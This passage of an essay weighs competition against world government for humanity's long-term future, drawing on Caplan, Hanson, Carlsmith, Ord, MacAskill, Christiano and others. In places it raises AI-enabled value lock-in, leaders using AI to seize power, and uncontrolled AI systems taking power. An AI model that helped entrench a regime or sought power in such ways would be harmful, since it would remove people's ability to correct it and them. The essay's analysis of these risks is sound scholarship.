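| Chance that each condition holds, if the earlier ones don't | Minimum chance of an evolutionary future |
|---|---|
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 0.8% |

Someone would put the minimum below 1 per cent only if they thought each condition was nearly 80 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones had failed. The conditions would also have to last. These figures assume that humanity survives and that uncontrolled AI systems don't take power first, so the unconditional probability is lower.

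The formula gives only a minimum because a world government makes choice possible without guaranteeing it. The formula also doesn't measure how bad an unchosen future would be, a question Assadi leaves to others. He warns that efforts to prevent such a future may achieve little. If competition has shaped history much more than deliberate choices have, we should doubt that ours will be an exception. He suggests that promoting coordination among many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government, which would increase the risk of global tyranny.

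### Why a world tyranny might last

Nazi Germany lasted twelve years, until its enemies conquered it. The Soviet Union and Maoist China became less totalitarian without being defeated in war, after Stalin and Mao died and their successors relaxed control. In a post for Econlib (2005), Bryan Caplan calls succession the key to how long totalitarian rule lasts.

Rival countries make succession harder. A regime that wants to keep up with them has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and those leaders may then lose faith in the system. If it keeps them ignorant, it falls behind. North Korea shows that a regime can fall behind and still survive for a long time. Its ruling family has passed power down for three generations while the country has become far poorer than South Korea.

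A world state would not face this choice. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) argues that its leaders would have no better society to compare their own with, and no need to borrow ideas from one. They could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them, because rulers who forbid all change don't have to work out which changes are dangerous.

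Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. In the chapter, he also puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one.

If the 25 per cent figure is about right, a world government is a very risky remedy. Suppose it would halve the chance that competition ruins the future, and that lasting tyranny would be as bad as that ruin. A world government would then be worth creating only if the chance of ruin without it were above 50 per cent. If tyranny were twice as bad, it would not be worth creating at any probability. A world government with strong protections against tyranny might do much better, but Caplan's argument implies that nobody outside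 it could help if those protections failed.

His account also supports part of the sufficiency claim. Free rivals make totalitarian states harder to sustain, so competition between states helps to prevent lasting totalitarianism. This works only while some rivals are free, and it doesn't address the harm that free rivals can do.

### How AI could make values permanent

If medicine could prevent ageing, a tyrant might never need a successor. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that advanced AI could preserve a society's values for a very long time. This would be a form of lock-in, in which values or institutions become fixed and nobody can correct them.

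Assadi, who draws on their work, explains why AI might preserve a regime's original values where people have failed to. Written constitutions lose some of their authors' meaning, and later generations may disagree with what remains. AI systems could store a far more detailed description of the original values and use error correction to keep it intact. They need not age or die, and if one began to drift from its original goals, the others could restore it to an earlier state. They could also enforce laws, so the regime would not have to rely on each new generation of officials to believe in it.

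The same methods could protect good values, and Assadi counts this as a way for humanity to choose its future. Bostrom's singleton would need similar methods to keep its constitution stable, but they would also protect any moral mistake its founders made.

Goldstein and Salib point out that Finnveden and colleagues assume a single dominant institution whose military and economic power nobody can contest. No such institution has ever existed, so Goldstein and Salib think the main question is how one could emerge. They see no obvious way for advanced AI to produce one in a liberal democracy, where elections, individual rights and the separation of powers exist partly to prevent anyone from becoming so dominant.

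Finnveden and colleagues suggest that most of the world's powers might create the institution by agreement, with AI systems enforcing a compromise between the powers' values. Goldstein and Salib doubt that groups in a liberal society would want this. Contracts and legislation already let them make commitments of different lengths, and it is unclear why they would prefer one they could never revise.

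This is a good reply to the claim that advanced AI automatically leads to lock-in. It is less reassuring about conquest, since a dominant institution could come from an autocracy, or from a democracy whose leaders used AI to seize power. Groups might also accept a permanent bargain if they feared that a rival would soon impose something worse. If liberal societies do reliably prevent any institution from becoming dominant, they also prevent most forms of the singleton that Bostrom thinks might be necessary.

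### Decay without rivals

Robin Hanson also thinks that people will probably try a stronger world government. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that such a government, with no outside threats, could preserve itself even if it was harmful, and might have little interest in improving. He expects it to attempt more than it can deliver.

Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* argues that global governance might make the whole world system decay. Organisms age, and legal systems, software and firms tend to become harder to change and less effective. In a competitive world this does limited damage, because newer firms replace old ones and better-run countries overtake their neighbours. If each of ten societies independently had an even chance of decaying beyond repair over some long period, all ten would fail in only about one case in 1,000. A single world society with the same weakness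 would fail half the time.

Hanson applies this reasoning to culture in *Long Views Are Competitive*, on Overcoming Bias. He notes that people have the desires they do because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Rivalry between cultures keeps customs from becoming too harmful to the groups that practise them. Hanson fears that if the whole world adopted one culture and suppressed its rivals, harmful customs could spread with nothing to correct them.

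Hanson criticises long-term planners who debate what they want and assume that they can overrule competition. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can easily survive for a year, but probably not for decades. He therefore thinks that long-term planners should pay more attention to competition than other people do. A commenter on the post replies that if strong competition leads to the same result whatever we do, we should focus on futures where it is weaker, because we can influence only those. That is a good reason to look for ways to limit competition, but it doesn't show that any exist.

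Another commenter thinks the world has been trying a version of this since 1945. The great powers have largely prevented wars of conquest, so badly governed states survive that stronger neighbours might once have absorbed. The commenter accepts that this has also averted tremendous suffering. States can still lose people and investment to better-run countries, so peace doesn't remove all the pressure to improve.

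But competition maintains only what helps a group compete. Farming societies displaced foragers without giving most of their members better lives, and a culture could stay vigorous for thousands of years while treating people or animals terribly. Hanson's argument shows that ending competition has a downside, but not that the customs competition preserves are worth having.

A bad world government might at least decay and collapse. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he had overlooked the more worrying possibility of a competent government with bad values. His example is futarchy, his proposed system in which voters choose goals and betting markets help choose policies to achieve them. Such a government might prevent its own collapse and pursue the wrong goals very effectively.

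### Banning only the worst competitors

Joe Carlsmith looks for a remedy narrower than general control. His main concern is locust values, held by agents that seek only growth, and he suggests the best futures would probably require a ban on creating such agents. Society might also have to limit reproduction, military build-up or the settlement of space.

A ban on locusts would leave most ways of life alone, so it would not be totalitarian in itself. But enforcers would have to find every forbidden agent before it grew too strong. Inspectors can look for nuclear weapons without supervising everything a country does, because making the material takes large and unusual facilities. Even so, North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. A dangerous mind might run on ordinary computers anywhere, and inspectors who could find it could probably also find a political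 dissident's private writings.

Ordinary companies and governments could also drift towards locust values. Inspectors enforcing a ban on those values would have to decide when ambition had become a forbidden value, and a ruler could use that judgment against any rival. Carlsmith compares such a ban to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because he had heard that one would overthrow him.

Carlsmith is not sure that control of this kind is possible without stopping growth and learning. He also warns against comparing unrestrained competition with an ideal version of control, because an attempt at control might produce a tyranny or an incompetent monopoly. Even a successful ban could leave a civilisation weaker if it later met aliens that had never restrained themselves, although he guesses that we may have no such neighbours.

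### A long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would be safe from catastrophe and could debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before locking in values or spreading to other stars.

Goldstein and Salib object that a free economy would keep growing while society reflected. At 3 per cent growth a year, output would be more than 360 times as large after 200 years. If society has to finish reflecting before radical change arrives, it would have to block even modest growth. That could require bans on advanced AI and space settlement, and a government strong enough to enforce them. They add that if the proposal only means that people should keep discussing and revising their values, liberal societies have been doing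 so for centuries.

A supporter could answer that growth is possible without irreversible choices. People could build better hospitals, or study other stars with better telescopes, without sending colonists to those stars, so a ban on launches would be much less restrictive than a ban on growth. By Ord's estimate, a 200-year delay would also put only about one part in 25 million of distant resources out of reach.

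But growth would make such a ban harder to enforce. As technology improved, smaller groups could afford to launch probes, and one successful launch might be impossible to recall. The authorities would have to watch more people each century or restrict the technology itself. They might also be reluctant to declare the reflection finished, since that would end their special powers.

Goldstein and Salib discuss a quicker version, in which a superintelligent AI system does the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. If its conclusions seemed strange, society could force people to obey them, which would be illiberal. Or it could let the system argue its case like anyone else, but then the system might persuade no one, however good its reasons were.

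### Separating deliberation from competition

Paul Christiano has proposed letting competition continue while protecting people's thinking from it. AI systems would earn money, negotiate and defend property on their owners' behalf. Meanwhile, the owners could take their time deciding what they value, then use the resources accordingly. If the systems were good enough, slow and careful thinkers would not lose influence to people who acted without thinking.

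This would require much less central control than a long reflection, because nobody would have to stop the economy. It would still need secure property and AI systems that served their owners faithfully. Those systems would also have to recognise manipulation, since a rival who could change an owner's wishes would control everything the owner's AI did. In an unfamiliar situation, an AI system might not know what its owner wanted and would have to ask her, which would bring her back into the contest.

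Settling space creates a further difficulty, because ships that leave early could carry people beyond the reach of any shared discussion, while waiting could mean losing territory. Christiano expects strong global coordination before large-scale settlement, and he thinks agreements could keep people who deliberate slowly from falling far behind. He estimates that each year of delay would lose about a billionth of the future's value. If he is right, almost everyone could wait without losing much, but someone would still have to stop the few who refused to wait.

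One critic of the proposal doubts that people reason well without competitive pressure. Much of what we think of as good reasoning spread from the European Enlightenment, partly through conquest and partly because other societies wanted to avoid being conquered or to become as rich. People also argue to gain status and allies. If AI systems took over the competition for such things, their owners might stop thinking carefully, or drift into beliefs that nothing would correct. The critic expects poor deliberation to destroy more than half of the future's potential value.

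Christiano is more optimistic. He guesses that about 10 per cent of the value will be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent to ones that are harder to avoid. He thinks competition might prevent about half of the first group but few of the second. Neither he nor the critic has much evidence for these numbers. We can observe societies losing good habits of thought, but not yet whether they recover them over thousands of years.

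Christiano thinks the first 10 per cent comes mainly from people's ability to lock in a mistaken view, and that totalitarianism accounts for only a small part of this risk. A free person could tell her AI to preserve her current beliefs and block any argument that might change them. If most people with such AIs did this, the future could be locked in even though they remained independent and no one ruled them. Christiano doubts that a global democracy would clearly do better than a totalitarian society in this respect, since its citizens could also make a bad choice permanent.

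His preferred remedy is to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, even when people want to make them. There is a modest legal precedent, since many countries refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. A similar rule could prevent people from permanently giving up the ability to reconsider their beliefs, while leaving them free to keep those beliefs for as long as they liked. Courts could apply the rule to agreements that need a court to enforce them. It would be much harder to apply to instructions that people give privately to their own AI systems, unless the makers of those systems were required to make them refuse.
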